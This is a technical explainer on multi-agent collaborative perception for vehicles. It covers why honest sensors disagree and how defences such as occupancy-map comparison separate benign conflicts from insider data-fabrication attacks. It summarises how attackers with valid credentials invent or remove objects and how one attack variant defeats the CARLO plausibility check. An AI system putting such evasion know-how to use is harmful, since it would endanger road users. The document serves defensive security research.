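# Telling attacks from honest disagreement between sensors in multi-agent perception

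## How machines share what they see, and why a conflict between them is hard to read

In collaborative perception, several vehicles, robots or roadside units share sensor data, or results computed from it, to build one picture of the scene around them. This helps because a camera, a radar or a lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) detects only what is within range and in a clear line of sight. A car waiting to turn left cannot detect the traffic behind a row of parked vehicles, and a robot forklift cannot detect a worker round the end of a rack, but a machine in a different position often can. *Multi-agent Collaborative Perception for Robotic Fleet* (Singh, Raut and Choudhary, 2024) reviews uses on roads and in warehouses, though most of the research concerns cars with lidar.

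The ego vehicle is the machine that receives the messages and has to act on them. A collaborator is any other participant that sends it perception data. Their reports often contradict one another, usually for innocent reasons and occasionally because of tampering. It is hard to tell which, partly because of what the messages contain.

### What the machines send

In early fusion, collaborators send raw sensor data. For lidar, this is a point cloud, the set of three-dimensional points where laser pulses hit something. The ego vehicle merges the clouds and runs one detector on the result. The detector is a neural network that finds objects and draws a box around each. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still treats fusing raw measurements as the gold standard when bandwidth is ample and calibration is impeccable, but neither is a safe assumption on the road.

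In late fusion, each machine runs its own detector and sends only the list of objects it found. The messages are small, and the machines can use different sensors and software. But merging the lists cannot recover an object that every local detector missed, as Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*.

Intermediate fusion lies between the two. Collaborators send features, the arrays of numbers that a neural network computes on the way from raw data to objects. These usually form a bird's-eye-view grid, a ground plan of the area divided into cells, with a set of numbers for each cell. *CoBEVMoE* (2025), which proposes one such fusion method, writes the grid of participant $i$ as $\mathbf{x}_i \in \mathbb{R}^{C\times H\times W}$, meaning $H$ rows and $W$ columns of cells with $C$ numbers in each. If cells are 0.4 metres on a side, a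 strip of road 200 metres by 80 metres needs 100,000 cells. A person can learn little from inspecting a feature message, because none of the numbers plainly means "pedestrian" and the network produces boxes only in later layers, from the fused grid.

Object lists are easier to read, and Europe has a standard for them. *Collective Perception Service* (2023), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, requires a position and a detection time for each object. A sender may add its sensor types, its fields of view, and "perception regions", stretches of road that let a receiver work out which ground is unoccupied. Without these regions, a list that contains no pedestrian could mean either that the sensor found the spot empty or that it never covered the spot.

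### Three vehicles and a parked van

Take three connected vehicles at a junction. The ego vehicle is about to drive straight on. A van stands at the right-hand kerb about 25 metres ahead, and it hides a patch of road just beyond it, where a pedestrian may be about to step out. Vehicle B is coming the other way and faces the patch from the front. Vehicle C waits in a side street on the right, and its line of sight to the patch runs close along the van's kerb side. B reports a pedestrian on the patch. C reports none there. (Singh and colleagues illustrate the benefits of sharing with nearly the same scene, except that in theirs every other machine confirms the pedestrian.)

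Before the ego vehicle can compare the two reports it has to put them into one coordinate system. B measures from its own position and heading, together called its pose, and sends that pose along. If $p_B$ is the pedestrian's position as B measures it, $t$ a vehicle's position on a shared map, $\theta$ its heading and $R(\theta)$ a rotation by that angle, then the position relative to the ego vehicle is

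$$p_{\text{ego}} = R(\theta_{\text{ego}})^{\top}\bigl(R(\theta_B)\,p_B + t_B - t_{\text{ego}}\bigr).$$

Suppose B is 50 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and 4 metres to its left, facing the opposite way, and reports a person 20 metres in front of B and 8 metres to B's left. The formula rotates B's measurements and puts the person 30 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and 4 metres to its right, on the hidden patch. Two of the terms, $t_B$ and $\theta_B$, come from B alone. If B has its own heading slightly wrong, the formula puts the person in the wrong place even though B's detector made no error.

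The software must next decide which reports concern the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical boxes). If a pedestrian's box, 60 centimetres square, shifts sideways by 30 centimetres, its IoU with the original falls to 0.33. If a 4.5-metre car's box shifts forward by the same distance, the IoU is still 0.88. With a matching threshold of 0.5, the software would match the two car boxes but count the pedestrian as two people.

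Many late-fusion systems then apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box in each overlapping group and deletes the rest. At the junction, B's box stays because it overlaps no other box, and C's empty list has no effect. The system therefore settles the conflict in favour of B, the vehicle that reported an object, without testing whether B was right.

### What could have happened

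Five kinds of cause can produce this conflict, and most of them work whether or not anybody is standing there.

| Cause | If a pedestrian is there | If nobody is there |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked view | Something hides the person from C | Does not explain B's report |
| Detector error | C's detector missed the person | B's detector took a post for a person |
| Misplaced report | C detected the person, but a position error put the box elsewhere | B detected a real person who stands elsewhere |
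| Lie | Whoever controls C deleted the person from its message | Whoever controls B invented the person |
| Altered physical object | Somebody put up an object that conceals the person from C's side | Somebody put up an object that resembles a person from B's side only |

The ego vehicle has one report that the patch is occupied and one that it is empty. From these alone, it cannot tell which report is correct or whether the wrong one was deliberately falsified.

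A conflict raises the odds of a lie, but often not by much. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the prior odds by how many times more often such a conflict occurs with a lie than without one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one encounter in 10,000 involves a lie, that a lie always causes a conflict, and that honest vehicles disagree about a half-hidden pedestrian one time in five. The conflict then multiplies the odds by five, to about one in 2,000. An honest cause is still far more likely, and this calculation can't be used to tell whether to suspect B or C.

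A conflict is a benign disagreement when every sender transmits what its sensors and software actually produced. It is an adversarial inconsistency when somebody caused it on purpose, by falsifying a message or altering the physical scene. A conflict caused by an altered object fits both definitions, because somebody caused it on purpose but no sender falsified a message.

### An attacker with valid credentials

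The usual attacker in this literature is an insider. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker physically controls at least one participating vehicle, and so can manipulate its sensors, change its software and transmit any data they choose. It also assumes that the attacker cannot break the cryptography and that some nearby vehicles are honest.

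In their notation the ego vehicle normally computes

$$y = g\bigl(f(V), f(A), f(X^{0}), \dots, f(X^{N})\bigr),$$

where $V$ is its own lidar data, $A$ the data of the vehicle that the attacker controls, $X^{0}$ to $X^{N}$ the data of the honest collaborators, $f$ the processing before sending and $g$ the processing after it. The attacker replaces $f(A)$ with $f(A)+\delta$. The task is to find a $\delta$ that makes an object appear or vanish at a chosen place while the message still looks like something a real sensor could have produced.

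Digital signatures do not prevent this. A signature lets the receiver verify that a message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody changed it on the way. But the insider holds a valid key and, as Zhang and colleagues note, can alter the data before the protocol protects it. A message reporting an invented pedestrian would therefore still carry a valid signature. Secure hardware that shields the perception software might help, but they consider it difficult to deploy and open to attacks of its own.

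The skill an attacker needs depends on the type of fusion. In late fusion, the attacker only has to edit a box. In intermediate fusion, the attacker must tamper with those unreadable grids, but anyone who takes over a vehicle also gets a copy of the model to practise on. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) explains that collaborators need compatible features, so manufacturers or service providers typically train one model centrally and distribute it to every vehicle. Zhang and colleagues report success rates above 86% in simulated traffic for their attacks on early and intermediate fusion.

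European standards do provide for insiders. ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026) defines a misbehaving entity as a station "sending false or misleading messages using valid certificates", and a note to the definition covers faulty stations as well as malicious ones. Vehicles report such stations to a central authority, which can have the stations' certificates revoked. This process does not run in real time, however, so the ego vehicle at the junction has to act on the information it already has, without waiting for a ruling.

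### Two ways to fail

If the ego vehicle accepts a falsified message, it can brake hard for a pedestrian who does not exist, or drive on because the message removed a real one. One wrong object is enough to cause danger. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) gives the example of a left turn across traffic, where leaving out one approaching car creates the danger even if every other report is correct.

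The ego vehicle can also wrongly reject honest data. Suppose the pedestrian is real, C's view is blocked, and the ego vehicle's software classifies B as malicious because no other participant confirms its report. It then discards B's data, which includes the only clear view of the patch. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to what it calls the attribution assumption. Many defences blame a conflict on the participant that disagrees with the others and presume that it is probably malicious. This presumption fails when honest vehicles perceive the same object differently from different angles. ETSI's perception standard states only that enough independent and honest sources "may allow" a receiver to identify manipulated data, and at the junction there is at most one such source on each side.

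Two figures measure these failures. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that do. In simulated scenarios, Zhang and colleagues' defence had a detection rate of 91.5% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Both figures count only alarms, so an attack by B counts as detected even if the system identifies C as the attacker.

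A third figure, average precision (AP), measures how well a system finds objects in general. It is calculated from a list of the detector's boxes, ranked from most to least confident. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that match a real object (usually by an IoU threshold), and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP averages precision over all levels of recall. For example, if there are two real pedestrians and three boxes that are right, wrong and right in that order, precision is 1 at the first find and 2/3 at the second, so AP is 83%. Because AP averages over thousands of objects, it hardly changes when one pedestrian disappears from one message.

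### Two sets of recordings

Much of the evidence on attacks and defences comes from two public datasets. Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2021) generated *OPV2V* in a driving simulator. It has 73 scenes and 11,464 frames, with two to seven connected vehicles in each frame and about three on average. With the widely used PointPillars detector and an IoU threshold of 0.7, sharing raised AP on the simulator's standard towns from 60.2% for the ego vehicle alone to 78.1% with late fusion, 80.0% with early fusion and 81.5% with intermediate fusion. Larger simulated datasets now exist, such as *SimBEV2X* (2026), which has 258 scenes. OPV2V annotates only vehicles, so it has no labelled equivalent of the pedestrian at the junction.

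The dataset *V2X-Real*, by Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), contains 33,000 lidar frames recorded on real roads by two cars and two roadside units. The frames have 1.2 million annotated boxes in ten classes, including pedestrians. Most of the data involving the roadside units comes from one intersection and the streets around it. The review *Collective Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2024) places the intersection in Los Angeles and describes the range of scenarios as limited.

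Detectors score much lower on pedestrians than on cars, even when they share data. With a car as the ego vehicle and an IoU threshold of 0.5, the best fusion method raised AP for cars from 35.9% without collaboration to 60.3%, but for pedestrians only from 13.1% to 18.6%. Late fusion lowered the pedestrian score to 11.8%. Xiang and colleagues attribute the weak pedestrian results to the few laser points that hit a person. Some of the gap must also come from the IoU threshold, which is harsh on small boxes; at 0.3 the best pedestrian score is 36.7%. Detectors often miss or misplace pedestrians, so C's report of an empty patch is weak evidence that the patch is empty.

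The annotators had the same problem. They labelled each car's data separately, and where the boxes from different viewpoints disagreed, Xiang and colleagues took the ego vehicle's version as the truth. This convention is sensible for scoring a detector but less suited to studying disagreement, because it means some of the disagreements are already resolved in the ground truth.

Neither OPV2V nor V2X-Real contains a real attack, so researchers have to add their own. Zhang and colleagues did this for their simulated test set, Adv-OPV2V, and Liu and colleagues did it on both datasets.

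## Why honest sensors disagree

OPV2V and V2X-Real contain no real attacks, so every conflict in the original recordings has an innocent cause. *The Value of Disagreement* (Lyu, Pesch and O'Driscoll, 2026) illustrates four such causes: an error in the sender's satellite position, a message that arrives late, a wrong match between two reports, and a difference in viewpoint or sensor. Blocked views and ordinary detector errors also cause conflicts. Some causes shift an object's reported position by a few centimetres, while others make the object disappear from a report for as long as the vehicles stay where they are.

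### Blocked views and distant objects

An obstacle of width $w$ at distance $d$ from a sensor hides a strip about $wD/d$ wide at distance $D$. A van 2 metres wide and 25 metres away hides a strip about 4 metres wide at 50 metres, wider than a typical lane. In open space a lidar covers a circle, but in a dense street nearby objects cut that circle into an irregular shape, as Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues show in *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025). Software that compares sensors without allowing for this shape can mistake a blocked view for an attack.

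Partly blocked views are harder to judge. At the junction, a small step by the pedestrian determines whether C's lidar gets returns from most of the body or from one shoulder.

Distance thins out the evidence even when nothing is in the way. A lidar sends its pulses at fixed angular steps, and the gaps between them widen as they travel. For an upright surface of width $w$ and height $h$ at distance $d$, the number of returns is roughly

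$$n \approx \frac{w}{d\,\alpha}\cdot\frac{h}{d\,\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the horizontal and vertical steps in radians. With steps of 0.2° and 0.4°, a person half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall produces about 87 returns at 20 metres and about 14 at 50 metres. Two vehicles at those distances can run identical software and still reach different conclusions. *Uncertainty-Driven Efficient Communication for UAV-Based Collaborative Perception* (2026), which concerns drones, treats sparse or absent returns as the sign of a poorly observed area, whether distance or an obstacle is the reason.

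Zhang and colleagues deal with this by having each vehicle label everything beyond about 50 metres as unknown. They found that over 80% of their defence's false alarms lay 60 metres away from any honest vehicle.

Vehicles on opposite sides of an object also receive returns from different surfaces. If one is behind a lorry and the other in front of it, each detector has to estimate how far the lorry extends beyond the face it has measured. Suppose the lorry is 12 metres long and both detectors estimate 8. One box then covers the rear 8 metres and the other covers the front 8 metres. Their IoU is 0.33, so software with a matching threshold of 0.5 counts two lorries. The same kind of error on a car (4 metres instead of 4.5) gives an IoU of 0.78, and the boxes still match.

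### Errors in position, heading and time

When a sender's estimate of its own position is wrong, every object it reports shifts in the same direction and by the same amount. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), a simulation of motorway traffic, models this satellite-positioning error with a standard deviation of 2 metres.

A heading error rotates the objects around the sender instead, so distant ones move further. The sideways shift is about

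$$\Delta \approx d\,\theta,$$

with $\theta$ in radians. An error of 0.2° moves an object 50 metres away by about 0.17 metres, and one 20 metres away by only 0.07 metres. *CorAl* (2022), a method for checking whether radar or lidar scans line up, also relies on this proportionality to explain some of its results.

The size of such errors in practice is less clear. Zhang and colleagues tested their defence with errors of up to 0.2 metres and 0.2°, because vehicles can now locate themselves to within 0.1 metres. But *V2U4Real* (2026), a dataset recorded by a car and a drone, compares the headings that annotators gave the same target from different participants' data. The standard deviation was 1.5°, both in its own recordings and in an earlier dataset, V2V4Real. Some of that must be annotator inaccuracy. If all of it were heading error, an object at 50 metres would typically be off by 1.3 metres.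 Vehicle B at the junction is about 21.5 metres from the pedestrian, so the same error would shift its report by 0.56 metres, nearly the width of the pedestrian's box.

Position errors of this size lower accuracy even in systems designed to handle them. In *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026), a model trained with noisy positions fell from 91 to 82 AP as the standard deviation of the noise rose from zero to 1 metre, even though it could also use data from a simulated roadside unit whose position was exact. *mmCooper* (2025) tested heading errors of up to 0.8° on three datasets, and every model in the comparison got worse as the error grew.

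A time offset between sensors shifts the apparent position of moving objects only. Suppose two vehicles exchange occupancy maps, which label each area of the ground free, occupied or unknown, and one map is 100 milliseconds older than the other. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in that time. If the car is 1.9 metres wide, the newer map labels a strip of 1.5 × 1.9 = 2.85 square metres at its front occupied, while the older map labels it free. The labels are reversed for a strip of the same size at its rear, so the honest conflict covers 5.7 square metres in total. Zhang and colleagues put the area that a fake vehicle affects at roughly 10 square metres, so the two areas are similar in scale.

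For a car 4.5 metres long, the same delay lowers the IoU of the two boxes to 0.5, the usual matching threshold. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves only 14 centimetres in that time, and the IoU stays above 0.6. Robustness tests often include longer delays, and *GT-Space* (2026) uses 100 to 500 milliseconds. After half a second the car has moved 7.5 metres and its old and new boxes no longer overlap, so a simple merging rule will keep both. *CoAnchor* (2026) describes the equivalent in intermediate fusion, where delay and position error together can produce duplicated structures and "motion ghosts".

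Some offset remains even if messages arrive instantly, because lidars that complete a sweep every 100 milliseconds do not all start their sweeps at the same moment. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by estimating how each occupied area is moving and shifting it forward to a common time. They tested the correction by delaying frames by 100 milliseconds half the time. With false positives below 5%, it raised the share of false boxes the defence found from 35% to 60%, and the share of missing boxes from 15% to 40%. The correction works less well if the object changes speed. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared ends up 4 centimetres short of its predicted position after 100 milliseconds, and 1 metre short after 500.

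### Misses, phantoms and wrong matches

Detectors also fail on objects that are near and in plain view. Liu and colleagues measured this as a baseline for their attack experiments, using two lidar detectors, PIXOR and PointPillars, with each vehicle working alone. In each scene they picked one vehicle at random and tested whether it detected an ordinary car that was within 40 metres and visible both to it and to at least one other participant. They counted a miss only if none of the detector's boxes overlapped the car.

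| Dataset and detector | Chosen vehicle missed the car | At least one other vehicle detected it |
|---|---|---|
| OPV2V, PIXOR | 20.0% | 71.9% |
| OPV2V, PointPillars | 9.2% | 74.6% |
| V2X-Real, PointPillars | 33.3% | 72.5% |

If the chosen vehicle's misses were independent of the others', these rates imply that honest vehicles would disagree about a car in about 30% of frames on OPV2V with PointPillars and about 42% on V2X-Real. Independence is doubtful, since a car that is hard to detect from one side may also be hard to detect from the other, and the vehicles would then miss it together more often. Even so, the disagreement rate cannot be smaller than the gap between the two miss rates, 16 percentage points on OPV2V and 6 on V2X-Real. The one-in-five figure assumed for a half-hidden pedestrian in the junction example is therefore plausible, and may be too low.

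Lyu and colleagues found a much smaller number. In a 900-second simulation based on real traffic recordings, only 0.4% to 0.5% of object states were in confident conflict, meaning that a vehicle's own estimate and the one it had built from messages were about equally certain but put the object in different places. The two results are compatible because the rate of honest disagreement depends heavily on what one counts. Lyu and colleagues counted conflicts between two estimates of an object, whereas Liu and colleagues counted cars that a detector missed altogether. Lyu and colleagues also assumed identical sensors and perfect communication, which rules out several of the causes above.

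Detectors also produce phantoms, which are boxes where there is no object. *VeriFuse* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists false detections by roadside units among the problems that ordinary late fusion handles badly. Some apparent phantoms are real objects with badly placed boxes, and Zhang and colleagues report that most of their false alarms were of this type.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, which proposes a trust estimator called SABER, found that most such errors occurred at long range. When single vehicles worked alone in OPV2V scenes with three to five participants, most erroneous boxes were more than 50 metres from the vehicle. This makes an error at 15 metres somewhat more suspicious than one at 70. But the paper counts misses and phantoms together and doesn't give an error rate, so part of the pattern could come from there being more road, and more cars, at long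 range. However, the misses reported by Liu and colleagues all involved cars within 40 metres.

A disagreement can also arise after detection, when the software pairs reports of different objects. Suppose two pedestrians stand 1 metre apart and a position error shifts a collaborator's reports 0.6 metres to the right. If the collaborator has detected both people, the software can still pair the reports correctly by choosing the combination with the smallest total distance (1.2 metres, against 2.0 for the swapped pairing). But if a parked car hides the right-hand person from the collaborator, only the report of the left-hand person arrives, and its shifted position is 0.6 metres from that person and 0.4 metres from the right-hand one. The software pairs the report with the nearer person, so it records that the collaborator detected the right-hand person and missed the left-hand one, when the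 reverse is true.

Lin and colleagues reduce such mistakes by scoring each possible pair on overlap, distance and predicted motion together. But they argue that fixed geometric rules cannot establish why two participants disagree, so their system passes disputed boxes to a vision-language model, along with the laser points and any camera images.

### Different sensors and software

A lidar measures distance directly, while a camera has to estimate it. The drone study mentioned above therefore bases a camera's uncertainty on the confidence of its depth estimates, and a lidar's on the number of returns. If a camera's depth estimate is off by 10%, it will place a pedestrian who is 30 metres away 3 metres too near or too far, but get the direction almost exactly right. A lidar at the same spot wouldn't make this error, though it might get too few returns to recognise the pedestrian at all.

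Differences in software also cause disagreement. Singh and colleagues point out that participants on public roads will not all run the same model, so their confidence scores need a common scale. One detector may score boxes 0.9 when they are right 70% of the time, while another scores boxes 0.7 when they are right 90% of the time. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring of several overlapping boxes, so it would keep the one from the less reliable detector.

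In intermediate fusion, honest vehicles can disagree even when they run identical software, because an object's features depend on the viewing angle. Liu and colleagues studied the features that one defence, LUCIA, compares between vehicles, measuring the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) between the features of the same object seen from different angles. One test object was a hollow structure that laser pulses pass through from behind, so from there the lidar receives little except returns from the ground. That view did not produce the largest distance, and ordinary changes of viewpoint could alter the features about as much. A threshold low enough to catch the hollow object could therefore also flag an honest vehicle for looking at a normal car from a different side.

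### Which errors average out

If an error is random and independent from one frame to the next, patience removes it. Averaging $N$ measurements with random error $\sigma$ and a constant bias $b$ leaves a mean squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

With $\sigma$ = 0.3 metres, averaging over ten frames reduces the random error to about 0.09 metres, and averaging over a hundred reduces it to 0.03. Averaging does not reduce the 0.17-metre bias from a heading that stays 0.2° off. Satellite-positioning errors tend to drift slowly, so a sender's bias can easily last longer than an encounter at a junction. Many robustness tests add Gaussian noise to the true positions, as *GT-Space* does. If a test draws new noise for every frame, its errors are easier to average away than real ones.

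Detector errors vary in duration, but *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* finds that most are short-lived, and a tracker that follows objects from frame to frame can bridge a short gap. One tracker the paper cites runs at 30 frames per second and drops an established object only after 60 consecutive misses, or two seconds. However, in the paper's duration figures, each uninterrupted run of errors counts once, however long it is. If nine errors last one frame each and a tenth lasts 91 frames, 90% of the errors are brief, but the long one accounts for 91% of the frames with an error.

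*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that a detector's misses are correlated over time because they depend mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, such as distance or a black surface that absorbs laser light. If misses were independent, a detector that missed a car in 9.2% of frames would miss it ten times in a row in only about one of every 24 billion ten-frame sequences. The paper instead gives each object a hidden label, detectable or not, that tends to persist. If an undetectable object has a 98% chance of remaining so in the next frame, the average run of misses is 50 frames, or five seconds at ten frames per second. In the driving simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of such gaps affected collisions much more than the overall detection frequency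 did.

The causes differ in how long they last, and also in which of a sender's other objects they disturb.

| Cause | Which of the sender's objects it affects | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked view | Those behind the obstacle | When the sender, the obstacle or the object moves far enough |
| Few laser returns | Distant and small ones | When the sender gets closer |
| Position error | All, by the same amount | When the sender's position estimate improves |
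| Heading error | All, the distant ones most | When the sender's heading estimate improves |
| Time offset | Moving ones, along their paths | When the object stops or newer data arrives |
| Detector miss or phantom | Often a single one | Often within a few frames, unless something like dark paint causes it |
| Wrong match | Those close to one another | When the objects move apart |
| Different sensor or model | Those that this sensor or model handles poorly | Usually not during the encounter |

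A lie about one pedestrian leaves the sender's other reports intact, so it looks more like a blocked view, a detector error or a wrong match than a position or heading error. A blocked view can also last as long as any lie.

Software that treats a lasting cause of disagreement as a random one can overestimate the odds of a lie. In the junction example, which uses invented odds, one conflict multiplied the odds of a lie (one in 10,000) by five. If the software counted every new frame as fresh evidence, it would multiply by five each time. After six frames, or 0.6 seconds, the factor would be 15,625 and a lie would seem more likely than an honest mistake. But if the van blocks C's view, C's second report was almost certain to repeat its first, and the five later frames add almost no evidence.

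## Working out what each sensor could have seen

When a sensor reports nothing at a place, this is evidence that the place is empty only if the sensor could have detected something there. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* builds this rule into SABER, its trust estimator. A matching box counts as evidence that an object exists, but a missing box counts against the object only if the sender has declared the place visible. A message that never arrives doesn't count against the object.

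The rule also works by degrees. Let $v$ be the probability that the place was visible to a collaborator, and $m$ the probability that its detector misses a pedestrian who is visible. If a pedestrian is there, the probability that the collaborator reports nothing is

$$1 - v(1-m).$$

If nobody is there, the probability of an empty report is close to 1. With $m$ = 0.3 (an invented figure), an empty report divides the odds of a pedestrian by 3.3 if the vehicle could certainly see the place ($v$ = 1) and by 1.5 if $v$ = 0.5. If $v$ = 0, the odds don't change.

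The ego vehicle's failure to detect anyone at the junction is not evidence either way, because the van hides the patch from it. B has a clear view from the front. How much C can see depends on the van's position to within centimetres. Suppose the van's kerb side is 4.5 metres to the right of the ego vehicle's path, its far end is 27.5 metres ahead, and C's lidar is 15 metres ahead and 7 metres to the right. The line from C past the van's far corner then runs through the middle of the person, so the van hides half of the body. The van would hide the whole body if its side were 25 centimetres further to the right, and none of it if its side were 25 centimetres further to the left. C would have to move 1.5 metres sideways to make the same difference, because the corner is much closer to the person than to C.

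If the van does hide the patch from C, the reports no longer conflict, but B's report still has no support, and an invented pedestrian would also pass this check.

### Building an occupancy map

Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), a defence that Zhang and colleagues first published in 2023, has every vehicle send an occupancy map made from its own lidar data. The software first uses a detailed road map to discard laser points that lie off the road. It then fits a plane to the road surface and removes the points on it, leaving only points from objects. It groups these into dense clusters, draws a convex outline round each cluster and labels the inside occupied. Because no neural network has to recognise the object, a pedestrian whom C's detector misses can still appear on C's map if enough laser pulses hit the body to form a cluster.

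To find free ground, the software divides the area around the lidar into 360 sectors of one degree. In the basic version, each sector is free up to the nearest object point. The more precise version also uses the rings that the spinning lidar's stacked lasers trace on the ground, one ring per laser (64 in the simulated data). If several neighbouring rings in a sector contain only ground points, and no object point lies above the strip between them, the software labels that strip free. "Free" therefore means that laser pulses reached the road there. All remaining ground is unknown, as is everything beyond the range limit of about 50 metres.

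C's empty object list is consistent with three maps. If C's pulses reached the road across the whole patch, C's map labels the patch free, which contradicts B's report. If the pulses hit half of a person's body, the map may label a small area occupied, which supports B's report even though C's detector found nobody. If the van blocked the pulses, the map labels the patch unknown and neither supports nor contradicts B's report.

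To correct for the time offset between lidars, each sender attaches the estimated motion of its clusters to the map. The receiver uses this to shift the occupied areas to their estimated positions at the time of its own latest frame, then removes them from any free area they now overlap. A map takes up about 10 kilobytes. The procedure took 92 milliseconds on the in-vehicle computer used for testing, slightly less than the 100 milliseconds between lidar frames.

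### CAD's two checks

The first check compares the maps with one another. If $S_O^{(i)}$ is the area that vehicle $i$ labels occupied and $S_F^{(j)}$ the area that vehicle $j$ labels free, the conflicted area is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{occ}} = \bigcup_{i,j} S_O^{(i)} \cap S_F^{(j)}.$$

The formula leaves out unknown ground, so a blocked view cannot cause a conflict if it is mapped correctly. Since the time correction is never perfect, CAD ignores any conflicted region smaller than a threshold area, $\sigma_{\text{occ}}$. The choice of threshold matters most for small objects. A pedestrian 60 centimetres square covers 0.36 square metres, so a threshold of 0.5 square metres would suppress small errors along the edges of cars but also hide a conflict about the pedestrian.

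CAD then merges the maps, treating conflicted areas as unknown except where the ego vehicle's own map covers them. The second check compares the merged map with the boxes that collaborative perception produced. If $Y$ is the set of boxes, and $S'_F$ and $S'_O$ are the free and occupied areas of the merged map, CAD looks for

$$\varepsilon_{\text{spoof}} = \bigcup_{y\in Y} y\cap S'_F \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{remove}} = \bigcup_{s\in S'_O} s - Y.$$

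A box on free ground suggests an invented object, and an occupied area outside every box suggests a removed one. The two cases have separate area thresholds.

The second check is needed because an attacker can falsify its map as well as its perception data. If the false map doesn't conflict with the others, the first check finds nothing. But an invented car can only do harm if it appears in the ego vehicle's final result, where it may overlap ground that an honest vehicle has mapped as free. Zhang and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker in their tests.

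Comparing maps from different vehicles is also harder to evade than checking one message for physical plausibility, because an insider can simulate what its own lidar would record but can't alter another vehicle's recording. CARLO, an earlier plausibility check, measures how much empty space lies inside a detected box, because laser pulses do not pass through a solid car. When Zhang and colleagues tested it against their attack on early fusion, it detected 77.7% of attacks with a 3.9% false positive rate. When they let less than 30% of pulses pass through the fake surface, detection fell to 63.8% and false positives rose to 14.7%. When they let no pulses through, CARLO did little better than guessing, and the attack still worked in more than 70% of cases.

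### How well CAD worked

Zhang and colleagues built 300 simulated scenarios in which the attacker invents a vehicle and 300 in which it removes one. Each scenario lasts ten frames and has three to five connected vehicles, including the attacker. The target is less than 30 metres from the victim. Their results table gives two detection figures for each attack.

| Attack | Scenarios with an alarm at the target | Share of all errors in the frame that CAD found | False-positive rate |
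|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, invented object | 83.8% | 80.9% | 2.0% |
| Early fusion, removed object | 81.2% | 38.0% | 5.6% |
| Intermediate fusion, invented object | 83.4% | 80.1% | 2.0% |
| Intermediate fusion, removed object | 83.6% | 42.5% | 2.2% |
| Late fusion, invented object | 80.8% | 84.8% | 2.7% |

(Removal in late fusion almost never worked, so there was nothing for CAD to detect.)

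At the place under attack, CAD finds invented and removed objects at almost the same rate. In the frame-wide column, it finds invented objects twice as often as removed ones, but that column also counts honest detector errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low removal figures there mainly to ordinary misses beyond the range of the occupancy maps.

The paper's abstract gives an overall detection rate of 91.5%, which doesn't appear in any row of the table. The paper doesn't derive this figure, but it may come from dividing the table's alarm rates by its attack success rates. The attacks on early and intermediate fusion succeeded in 86.0% to 99.3% of scenarios, while the alarm rates are shares of all scenarios, including those where the attack failed. Dividing the sum of the four alarm rates by the sum of the four success rates gives 332.0/362.6, or 91.6%. The four false-positive rates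 average 2.95%, which matches the abstract's 3%. If the 91.5% was calculated this way, it is the share of successful attacks that CAD detected, assuming that failed attacks raised no alarms.

For pedestrians, whom Zhang and colleagues added to the simulation, the frame-wide detection rate was 78.4% with invented pedestrians and 38.2% with removed ones. These are close to the figures for vehicles, but the false-positive rates rose to 14.5% and 13.9%, because small mapping errors are large relative to a person. (The paper prints the labels for detection and false positives in the opposite order, which would contradict its own statement that false positives rose by about 12 points.)

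CAD can work only if at least one honest vehicle observes the place under attack. In the simulated scenes, honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim and 99.9% within 10 metres. The uncovered area is likely to include places behind obstacles, where the victim most needs other vehicles' help. Using the victim's own map alone lowered the frame-wide detection rates by only 7 to 14 percentage points, so many of the errors were in places that the victim could check for itself.

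Zhang and colleagues also recorded eight scenarios with three connected vehicles at Mcity, a test track in Michigan, and added the attacks to the recordings afterwards. CAD averaged a detection rate of 85.3% and a false-positive rate of 2.6%. In one scenario the attacker invented a vehicle in the victim's blind spot during a right turn, and the third vehicle's map exposed the fake when it was 15 metres from the victim. In another the attacker removed an approaching car as the victim pulled out of a parking place. The victim's own lidar still recorded a cluster there, which gave a warning 2.1 seconds before the potential collision. The tests included only one honest collaborator, so CAD had no evidence if neither that vehicle nor the victim could see the area in question.

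### Estimating a field of view

Other defences need only a sensor's field of view, the outline of the area it covers. Hallyburton and colleagues adapted two methods from computer graphics to estimate it from a lidar point cloud. Ray tracing projects the points onto the ground plane, finds the farthest return at each angle, and treats everything up to that distance at that angle as visible. The other method, a concave hull, wraps a polygon around the points as tightly as the user chooses. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) found in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* that ray tracing did better in all their tests.

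Ray tracing tends to err by claiming too much, partly because a ground plan discards height. If a lidar is mounted at height $H$, an obstacle of lower height $h$ at distance $d$ hides the ground behind it out to a distance of

$$\frac{dH}{H-h}.$$

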